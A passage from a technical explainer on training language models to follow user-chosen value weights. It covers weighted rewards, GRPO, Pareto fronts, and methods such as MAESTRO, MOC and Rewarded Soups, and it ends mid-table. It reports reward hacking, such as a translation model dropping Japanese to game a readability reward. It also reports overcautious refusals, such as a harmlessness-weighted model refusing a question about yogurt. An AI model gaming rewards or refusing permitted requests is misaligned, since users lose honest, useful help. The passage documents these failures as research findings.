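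Llama 3.1 8B carries information about the conflict between the system message and the user's instruction even when it follows the user, so it doesn't simply overlook the system message. Its activations just before it started writing predicted which instruction it would follow with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a prediction based only on the instructions and their wording. When the researchers changed the activations in a chosen direction, the share of coherent answers that followed the system message rose from 13.2 to 53.0 percent on four of the conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose instructions about format and style because a program can check them, and they leave open whether the same holds for conflicts over meaning.

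Conflicts over values may well differ from conflicts over format, because a model can partly satisfy both sides. The bank's model could recommend keeping the job and still explain fairly what the woman would gain by leaving. An answer can't be in both JSON and plain prose, so training on format conflicts gives a model little practice at this kind of compromise.

The hierarchy can also work against the user when the system message contains her own profile. Suppose an app stores the woman's questionnaire results there and, a year later, she says that independence now matters more to her than security. A model that strictly obeys the system message would keep following the old profile, even though both the profile and the update came from her. The developer can avoid this by writing in the system message that the profile describes the user and that anything she says about her values overrides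 it.

### Defaults that developers and users can change

AI companies publish rules about how much developers and users can adjust a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, but most of the document is guidelines that developers and users can change. In the examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but should refuse to help anyone make a bomb.

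Anthropic describes the values it intends for its models in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. The company says in *Claude new constitution* that it sets "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons, so that the model can use judgment in new situations. Under either company's approach, a request to put security before independence in career advice should be well within what can be adjusted. A user who puts power first could get blunter advice on negotiating a salary, but her profile wouldn't override the fixed rules.

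## Turning value weights into a training reward

A developer can also build the woman's values into the reward used in training, which takes one reward model for each objective and a set of preference weights. Suppose one reward model scores how well an answer serves security and another how well it serves independence. The weighted-sum reward for answer y to question x is

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)

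with another term for each further objective. The woman's weights are 0.7 for security and 0.3 for independence. If the advice to keep her job scores 0.8 on security and 0.2 on independence, its reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the advice to resign scores 0.1 and 0.9, its reward is 0.34. With the opposite weights the rewards are 0.38 and 0.66, so training would favour resigning.

The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the weighted sum as the reward. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how they compare. Each answer gets an advantage:

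(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others less.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

As in standard RLHF, developers subtract β times the distance between the new model and the starting model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the formula for the best model under this penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

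e^(r(x, y)/β)

and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the starting model tells people like the woman to keep their jobs 20 percent of the time and to resign otherwise. With the same weights and rewards of 0.62 for keeping the job and 0.34 for resigning, the ideal trained model recommends keeping the job 25 percent of the time if β is 1, 50 percent if β is 0.2, and 80 percent if β is 0.1. A high β can therefore leave a model close to its default values whatever the weights are. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

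### What a weighted sum can miss

Some reasonable answers never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The table shows the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of three answers, and their weighted sums for three weights on helpfulness.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Sum at weight 0.3 | Sum at weight 0.5 | Sum at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
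| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

B never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither A nor C scores higher than B on both objectives. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A's sum is 0.3 + 0.6w, which is higher than B's whenever w is above 0.42. C's sum is 0.9 − 0.6w, which is higher than B's whenever w is below 0.58. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions.

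Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain this geometrically. On a plot of the answers' helpfulness against their harmlessness, choosing by weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, whose slope is set by the weights, outward until it touches the last answer. B sits in a dent between A and C, so that last answer is always A or C.

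One reply is that a model doesn't have to give the same answer every time. If it gives A half the time and C the other half, it averages 0.6 on both objectives, which is better than B. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a similar result, that the set of achievable averages is convex when all such mixed policies are included. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that under the usual penalty and some technical conditions, each best trade-off can be reached by some weighting. Lee and colleagues caution that a single model's parameters may not be able to represent every mixture.

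The reply is right about averages, but a user who asks once gets one answer. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes scoring the average result from averaging the scores of individual results. Suppose a user judges an answer by the lower of its two scores. The mixture averages 0.6 on both values, so scoring its average result gives 0.6, which beats B's 0.55. But each answer the mixture gives has 0.3 as the lower of its two scores, so averaging the individual scores gives 0.3, and B wins. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, so a weighted sum doesn't reward balance within a single answer. In the workshop case, half of the people like her would get the answer to resign tomorrow, and the other half would get the answer never to resign. The balanced answer, to start on Saturdays and resign once the workshop covers its rent, could have a lower weighted sum than either of those.

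Other formulas can select B. The Chebyshev method measures how far each answer falls short of the best available score on each objective and picks the answer whose largest shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.35 for B and 0.6 for A and C. In a small simulated environment, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that this method reached several solutions in the dents, where weighted sums struggle, but missed many others. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training failures when using nonlinear formulas with PPO, in one case because the learning signal became too noisy. The weighted sum remains standard largely because it is easy to train on.

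### The Pareto front and hypervolume

The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs from which no objective can improve without another getting worse. If only single answers count, A, B and C are all on the front, but an answer scoring 0.5 on both objectives would not be, because B beats it on both. If mixtures of answers also count, B is not on the front either.

Hypervolume measures how much of the space a set of trade-offs covers. With two objectives, it is the area of all the rectangles that stretch from a reference point to each trade-off, counting overlaps once. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and C each cover 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and they overlap in a square of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Together they cover

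0.27 + 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.45

B adds a square of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, for a total of 0.5125. The half-and-half mixture would add 0.09 instead.

Lu and colleagues use such increases as a training signal. They multiply the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is larger when the latest version of the model has expanded the front. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. When accuracy had half the total weight, their method raised average accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens (words or parts of words). With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly.

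Hypervolume depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (0.2, 0.2) raises B's share of the total from 12 to 32 percent. Lee and colleagues set their reference point just below the worst scores of all the methods they compare, so their hypervolumes are of little use for comparison with other experiments.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. A model that gave security-minded advice to users who wanted independence, and independence-minded advice to users who wanted security, would have the same hypervolume as one that gave each group what it wanted. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the weighted sum each user would get, averaged over many weightings. This average is more relevant to value profiles than hypervolume is. On a summarization task, the method with the lowest hypervolume of the five they compared had the highest average.

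### Why a weight may not have the intended effect

Differences in scale between rewards can override a user's weights. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward's influence in GRPO grows with its standard deviation, in *MO-GRPO*. Suppose security scores have a standard deviation of 1 across answers to the same question, independence scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying by the woman's weights gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for security and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for independence. The correlation with the advantage is then 0.42 for security and 0.91 for independence, so training mostly follows the value she cares about less.

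Ichihara and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and readability varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. One output was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. They fixed this by subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for translations from the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

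Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't make them equally easy to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Even when each reward was scaled separately, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made a difference.

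They got better results by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent and changes in the weight had more predictable effects, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A developer could similarly reward a friendly tone only when the recommendation fits the user's profile. This method is less suitable for two conflicting values, because it makes one a condition for the other when the user wanted a trade-off.

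Correlations between rewards also affect how much the weights change a model's output. Lee and colleagues had reward models compare pairs of answers from a model not trained for any of the objectives. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on the better answer only 26 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent, so improving one usually worsens the other. Two reward models for summaries agreed 43.8 percent of the time. Because they conflicted so little, the trained model wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights.

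Positively correlated rewards can count the same quality twice. If a profile gives the neighbouring values security and conformity weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and gives independence 0.3, cautious advice may be rewarded under the first two and easily outscore advice that favours independence, although no single value has a majority of the weight. Conflicting values cause a different problem. If developers train for each value separately, the resulting changes to the model can interfere with one another when combined. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) aims to reduce that interference.

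Even with well-scaled rewards, equal steps in a weight rarely produce equal changes in the text. Suppose a model can give only answers A and C, is equally likely to give either before training, and is trained with a β of 0.1. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of A from 50 to 77 percent. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than one percentage point.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this by training models at evenly spaced weights, measuring how far apart their scores are, and choosing new weights that should space the scores evenly. They repeat this several times, starting each round from the existing models. They tested this on a small Qwen model that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest. The correction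 reduced this ratio to 2.9 on average, though it varied widely between batches of posts. A developer who offers users a slider could apply the same correction to its settings.

### Weights that change with the question

Fixed weights treat every question alike, although harmlessness matters more in a question about medication than in one about grammar. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, trained a small network to read a question and choose the weights. Its training examples come from answers that people preferred in existing datasets. The researchers score each preferred answer with all the reward models and turn the scores into target weights:

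wₖ = e^(rₖ/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ) + …)

where τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. If an answer scores 2 for honesty and 1 for helpfulness and τ is 1, the target weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

They used these weights to train Qwen 2.5 7B with four rewards: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model beat a fixed reference model 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent when all four weights were equal. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the figures were 47.3 and 41.4 percent. But equal weights were a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO with a single reward reached 55.3 percent on Arena-Hard and the best competing method reached 62.0 percent.

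The target weights also assume that an objective matters if an answer scores high on it, which is doubtful. A good answer about grammar may score high on harmlessness just because grammar is harmless. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weights taken directly from reward scores during training gave worse results than random weights. Preference Orchestrator, which three of the same researchers worked on, did better than random weights in its own tests, so the question is still open.

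Meta-Aligner adjusts the weights and the language model to each other. A small network produces weights for each question, and the language model receives them as numbers added to its last layer of activations. Meta-Aligner keeps the 70 percent of the model's answers with the highest reward scores and trains the model to make them more probable. It then adjusts the small network toward weights that would have made those answers even more probable, with the reward scores as a smaller influence. After training, users can supply their own weights.

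Xu and colleagues tested Meta-Aligner on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. On assistant tasks with the larger model, it achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and between helpfulness and humour, than Rewarded Soups, which averages separately trained models. The two methods were about equal on one pair of rewards for summaries. Meta-Aligner's scores changed fairly steadily with the weights, whereas with Rewards-in-Context, another method, raising a weight sometimes lowered the corresponding score.

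Both networks set weights from the question alone, so the woman would get the same weights as anyone else who asked about resigning. To tailor the weights to her, a developer would have to combine relevance with her own priorities, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do by multiplying the two.

### What "helpful", "harmless" and "humorous" measure

Most of these experiments use objectives that are only loosely related to human values. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, "helpful" and "harmless" are the scores of two reward models built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. "Humorous" is the score of a classifier that tends to favour short, casual replies, so some of the conflict between humour and helpfulness is about length.

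The harmlessness score has a more serious flaw. Models trained with a high weight on it refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness model penalized them. Lee and colleagues regard their other dataset, BeaverTails, as a cleaner test because its questions are harmful. But one question they show from it asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and the model refused to answer it with all the weight on harmlessness.

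High helpfulness scores don't guarantee good advice either. When someone asked Meta-Aligner's model whether touring musicians are always unfaithful, the version weighted entirely toward helpfulness said they were more likely to have affairs and cited an unnamed study, while the version weighted entirely toward harmlessness called the claim an exaggeration. A developer can catch some of these problems by rescoring the answers with reward models that weren't used in training, though two reward models may share a flaw.

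Even perfect scores on these objectives wouldn't determine whether the woman should resign, since both recommendations can be helpful and harmless. The experiments do show that weights can change a model's behaviour. To extend this approach to value profiles, developers would need a reliable reward model for each value, but people often disagree about how strongly a text expresses a given value.

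### One training run per weighting

The basic method produces one model for each set of weights. Lee and colleagues trained eleven versions of a seven-billion-parameter model to cover two objectives, with weights in steps of 0.1. Each took about nine hours on one A100 GPU. At the same spacing, three objectives have 66 weightings and Schwartz's ten values have 92,378. Training all 92,378 models would take one GPU almost a century, and the developer would have to repeat the work whenever a reward model or the starting model changed.

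## Training one model that reads the weights

A developer can avoid most of this cost by training a single model that takes the weights as an input. At each step, the developer draws a set of weights at random, gives them to the model with a question, scores the answer using those weights, and updates the model. In the workshop example, suppose the woman's weights and the opposite ones come up equally often. A model that ignores the weights averages a reward of 0.50 whatever it advises, while a model that reads them and adapts its advice averages 0.64. Training therefore pushes the model to read the weights. Afterwards, the woman can change her weights without retraining.

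In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested whether the weights given to the model and the weights used for scoring have to vary together. They gave Qwen3.5-9B one adapter for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and mixed the adapters in proportion to the weights. The table shows how much the model's average scores changed when they moved the weights from one extreme to the other.

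| What varied during training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights, together | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the weights the model received | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the weights used for scoring | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only one set was hardly better than varying neither. The researchers leave open whether the two sets must match exactly.

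### What the model receives

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) give the model target scores instead of weights. According to Lee and colleagues, the developer writes each answer's scores into its prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answer. After training, a prompt that asks for high scores should produce a high-scoring answer. The developer has to know the range of each reward and needs a rule for turning weights into scores. For example, a weight of 0.7 on security could mean asking for a security score of 2 or 4, and there may be no answer that reaches both that score and the one requested for independence.

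MO-ODPO (2025) puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers, the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards counts as better, and DPO trains on the pair. As with GRPO, the reward that varies most dominates unless the developer first puts the rewards on a common scale, which here requires knowing their ranges. The method also needs a model that already produces pairs in which each answer is better on a different value. If one answer is better for both security and independence, it is preferred under every weighting, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. When Lee and colleagues ran MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, the model's scores barely changed with the weights. They attribute this failure to their own setup, because the original experiments used a larger model, trained all its parameters and produced a good spread of scores.

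Other methods build the weights into the model's parameters. Panacea (2024) makes an adapter out of separate directions, each multiplied by a number that sets its strength. Training determines most of these numbers, but one per objective is simply the user's weight. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps several copies of some parameters and blends them according to the weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) locates this blending in the attention layers, which control how the model draws on earlier parts of the text. Karouzos and Aletras's method, LambdaMix, does something similar with adapters. Apart from a constant, each layer it changes becomes, for the woman,

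original layer + 0.7 × security adapter + 0.3 × independence adapter

LambdaMix trains the adapters together, under many different mixtures, so each one learns from answers that they produced jointly.

| Method | How the request enters | What the developer must settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | The range of each reward |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | The range of each reward, and how often to train on each weighting |
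| MOC | Weights in the prompt | A list of weightings to train on |
| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | How fast and how far the training weights may shift |
| Panacea, Conditional Language Policy | Weights in the parameters | Extra parameters for each objective, and how often to train on each weighting |

Putting the weights in the prompt lets a developer at least try out a new objective by describing it in words, whereas putting them in the parameters means adding parameters and training further for each one.

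### Which weights to train on

Methods that draw weights at random often use a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters control whether the draws cluster near equal weights or near the extremes. With two objectives and both parameters set to 5, only 4 percent of draws give one objective more than 80 percent of the weight. That share rises to 40 percent with both parameters set to 1, which makes every weighting equally likely, and to 59 percent with both set to 0.5.

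Lee and colleagues trained models with each of these settings. For harmlessness and helpfulness, a setting of 5 worked best. For humour and helpfulness, the same setting collapsed the front, so the model's scores hardly varied with the weights. Training more on the edges restored the front. They also report that MO-ODPO's developers got their best results with a setting of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. A setting that worked for one pair of values therefore may not work for security and independence.

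Training on a fixed distribution can also make the model worse for weightings that rarely come up. Suppose a change to the model raises the reward by 1 for 90 percent of draws but lowers it by 1 for the other 10 percent. The average reward rises by 0.8, so training favours the change, and people with the rare weightings get worse answers.

MAESTRO (October 2026), the method Lee and colleagues propose, keeps shifting training toward the weightings that the model currently serves worst. Both Dirichlet parameters start at 1. In each round, the system draws eight weightings, has the model answer a question under each, and replaces each parameter αᵢ with

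αᵢ × e^(−ηgᵢ)

where gᵢ estimates how much a larger αᵢ would raise the average score, and η sets the size of the step. If balanced weightings score worst, for example, both parameters grow and later draws cluster near the middle. The system then draws weightings for 64 questions from the new distribution and trains the model on them with PPO. When it adjusts the parameters, it scores each answer roughly by its rank among the eight, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. The researchers chose not to train on the single worst weighting alone, because that would neglect all the others and the worst one can change abruptly.

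One weakness of this design is that it treats the weights with the lowest weighted reward as "served worst", even though they may not have the most room for improvement. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a model that always picks the best answer earns 0.72 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 but only 0.60 when it has a weight of 0.5. MAESTRO would train more on the balanced weights even if the model had nothing left to learn there. In the experiments, it shifted toward balanced weights, where rewards were far lower than at the extremes. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible reward would solve this, but finding that reward would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO replaces. Even so, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed settings on both pairs of objectives.

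### MAESTRO's results on Llama 2 7B

MAESTRO's prompts begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The table compares MAESTRO with four other methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using questions from BeaverTails. Bone Soups is a variant of the model-averaging method Rewarded Soups. The last two columns give the weighted reward averaged over eleven weightings and the reward at each method's worst weighting. Scores are averages over five training runs.

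| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

MAESTRO's lead in the last column is especially relevant to value profiles, because a method with a good average can still work badly for a particular user's weighting. Its lead was even larger for humour and helpfulness, where its lowest reward was 1.08 and the next best was 0.67. On summaries, where the two rewards barely conflict, MAESTRO matched Bone Soups on hypervolume and came third on average reward.

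Training the eleven separate models took 101.94 GPU hours in all, so MAESTRO used about as many GPU hours as one of them. Lee and colleagues compare quality only by plotting the fronts, on which MAESTRO matched or beat the separate models. A model trained for one weighting should in principle do at least as well as a shared one, so the separate models had probably not reached their best results.

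The researchers also show how one MAESTRO model answered the earlier question about hunting for fun at three weightings.

| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Lists deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, bear and others, and calls hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Lists similar animals and adds that the person should check local laws and have the proper licence |
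| 1 | 0 | Refuses to answer |

The middle answer serves both objectives at once, which average scores alone couldn't distinguish from a half-and-half mixture of answers and refusals.

Lee and colleagues then asked a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, changing only the prompt. They also asked a model trained on humour and helpfulness to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. With the same prompts, the trained models' scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. The models had apparently learned something general about following percentages. If this also holds for values, a developer could train on a few values that have good reward models and describe the rest in the prompt. The test was fairly easy, though, because both pairs included helpfulness and the prompt defined humour as brief, casual writing with playful asides,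 which is simpler to produce than advice that puts tradition first.

They also rescored every method's answers on harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods based on reinforcement learning. They attribute this to its target scores, which tie the model to the reward models that produced them. *MATO* (2026) reports a similar weakness in trained methods more generally, including those that train a separate model for each weighting. The trained methods responded smoothly to the weights but were more likely than prompting to exploit flaws in the reward models without giving meaningful answers. Prompting produced better answers overall but gave poor control over the balance.

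### MOC and its penalty

Training on the weighted sum doesn't directly check that a user gets the balance she asked for. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add such a check in a method called Multi-Objective Control (MOC). The prompt contains a marker for each reward, followed by its weight. Training maximizes the weighted reward but subtracts a penalty when the rewards are too far from the weights. To make the two comparable, the researchers rescale each reward:

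(reward − average reward) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

The penalty applies when the average squared difference between the rescaled rewards and the weights exceeds 0.1. At each step, a formula balances the two parts of the objective, with the aim of finding an update that improves both.

An average answer scores 1 on every objective after this rescaling. With the woman's weights, such an answer would be 0.3 too high on security and 0.7 too high on independence, so the penalty would push hardest against independence. The penalty helps separate users with different weights, but it could give her less independence than she asked for.

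He and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with MOC on a single A6000 graphics card, using eleven weightings in steps of 0.1. The last column of the table shows Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, averaged over both pairs of objectives. Tau is the share of pairs of weightings whose results are in the right order, minus the share in the wrong order.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau |
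|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.85 |
| Separate runs | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 0.98 |

The separate runs covered only five weightings, which tends to lower their hypervolume and makes a perfect order easier to achieve. MOC also kept a perfect order on four groups of random weightings it had not trained on. This test was fairly easy, because any new weighting is within 0.05 of one used in training.

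Control was weaker with three objectives. When He and colleagues combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, Kendall's tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. MOC followed the weight on harmlessness best (0.83) and the weight on helpfulness worst (0.51).

On Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the penalty lowered Kendall's tau from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. Yet MAESTRO covered a wide front without such a penalty, perhaps because it describes each objective in the prompt or because it adapts its training weights. Neither team tested the other's method, so it's unclear which parts of the methods matter most.

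A model can also follow the weights and still produce a poor compromise. Someone asked MOC's model how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, its answer was to approach slowly or distract the animal with food, which is dangerous advice. With all the weight on humour, its answer was a really big hat. With equal weights, its answer was magical enchantments and leather armour, which wouldn't help either.

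### Tests on newer models

MAESTRO and MOC both limited answers in these tests to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which leaves little room to discuss a decision such as resigning. The starting model, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and was poor at following weights in a prompt, so the fourfold to fivefold gain from training could be much smaller for a current model that already follows detailed instructions.

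Karouzos and Aletras provide some evidence from newer models, though they didn't test MAESTRO. They built their own versions of MOC, Panacea and the prompt-based form of Conditional Language Policy, and used them to train four Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column shows how many times raising an objective's weight by 0.1 lowered its average score.

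| Method | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Steps in the wrong direction, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Conditional Language Policy (prompt) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 10 |

With MOC and Panacea, raising a weight was as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so these models had barely learned to follow the weights. In the original experiments, by contrast, MOC's scores followed the order of the weights perfectly.

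The training setup may explain part of the difference. Karouzos and Aletras replaced MOC's method of estimating advantages and used a learning rate (the size of each update) less than a tenth of the original. Their prompts also identified the objectives only by labels such as "pku_helpfulness". Lee and colleagues found that removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt reduced MAESTRO's range at the extremes. Still, LambdaMix learned to respond to the weights within the same number of updates, which suggests that putting the weights in the parameters can be faster than training the model to interpret them in the prompt. Panacea also puts the weights in the parameters, but its results were weak, so the benefit depends on how a method does this.

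On the larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the prompt-based method covered a range of 1.21 in harmlessness, compared with 1.68 for LambdaMix. That was about three times the prompt-based method's range on the smaller model. Larger models may therefore need less help to follow weights in a prompt, but none of these experiments used a frontier model.

LambdaMix's averages also hide irregular changes in individual answers. For a question about manipulative marketing techniques, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. Moving from equal weights to pure helpfulness raised the answer's scores on both objectives.

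Karouzos and Aletras measured how much training each method required by counting the answers the model had to write. LambdaMix and the prompt-based method each needed 32,000, training two models and merging them needed 64,000, and training five separate models needed 160,000. LambdaMix stores 13.2 million adapter parameters, twice the prompt-based method's 6.6 million, but that is still very small for a model of this size.

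### From two objectives to ten values

Some pairs of objectives don't need adjustable weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often two objectives rank a pair of answers to the same question differently. In a set of human-rated answers, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on only 2.7 percent of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4 percent, and users had to choose between them. A developer could run the same check on security and conformity before training a model on their trade-offs.

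The check was less reliable on answers rated by GPT-4. It predicted that helpfulness would be compatible with honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, but training on each pair lowered the second objective's score at every weighting. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, which in some cases averaged about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, the scores for both objectives rose. The experiments used old models with seven billion parameters, which may be more prone to repetition than current ones.

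Pairs that do conflict become harder to cover as the number of values grows, because random draws tend to spread the weight across many values. If every weighting of Schwartz's ten values is equally likely, only 2 percent of draws give any value more than half of the weight, and about 2 in 100,000 give security 0.7 or more. MAESTRO trained on about 30,000 BeaverTails questions, and a run of that length would probably not include a profile as focused on security as the woman's. Shifting the distribution during training might help, but MAESTRO can respond only to weightings it has already drawn. A developer could instead train on weightings that divide all the weight between two or three values. That would suit a system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, which picks the two most relevant values for each question.

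## Combining models trained on different objectives

Developers can also train one model for each objective and mix the models once a user has chosen how much weight to give each objective. Covering Schwartz's ten values would then take ten training runs instead of one for every weighting, and changing a weight would require no further training. But the mixture itself is never trained, so a blend of a security model and an independence model may not give sensible advice to someone who cares about both.

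### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced the best-known version of this idea. They copy a starting model once for each reward, train each copy separately with reinforcement learning, and average the copies' parameters. For the woman with the bicycle workshop, every parameter becomes

0.7 × its value in the security model + 0.3 × its value in the independence model

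The result is one model of ordinary size that runs at ordinary speed.

It is surprising that averaging models' parameters works at all, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case where it fails. An attention layer multiplies two tables of numbers together. Flipping the sign of every number in both tables leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But averaging the original tables with the flipped ones gives all zeros, so two models that behave identically can have a useless average.

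Averaging the parameters of models trained separately from scratch fails. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. When the models' parameters are this close, averaging them has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' outputs.

Rame and colleagues tested a condition called linear mode connectivity. It requires the mixture to score at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. For example, if the security model scores 0.8 on the security objective and the independence model scores 0.2 on it, an equal mixture must score at least 0.5.

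The condition held in all their experiments, which covered summaries, chatbot answers, image captions, image generation and a simulated walking robot. They also compared the mixtures with models trained directly on weighted rewards. The table shows the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Task | Averaged models | Separate run for each weighting |
|---|---|---|
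| News summaries (LLaMA 7B) | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries (LLaMA 7B) | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Two training runs therefore gave about the same range of trade-offs as a whole series. In image generation, mixing 10 or 20 percent of a model trained on one measure of beauty into a model trained on another even improved the score on the measure that second model was trained on.

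However, many of these objectives barely conflict. In the chatbot experiments, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Combining values that do conflict, such as security and independence, is a harder test. Shi and colleagues also proved that, under the usual distance penalty, the best model for a given weighting may not be any average of the separately trained models.

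### Correcting the straight line

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show what can go wrong with a model that has only two parameters, x and y. Call the two rewards security and independence:

security = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

independence = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Security is highest at (1, 1) and independence at (3, −1), so averaging the two specialists equally gives (2, 0). But independence falls off four times as steeply in the y direction, so the best compromise for equal weights is (2, −0.6), which is closer to the independence model.

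| Model | Position | Equally weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
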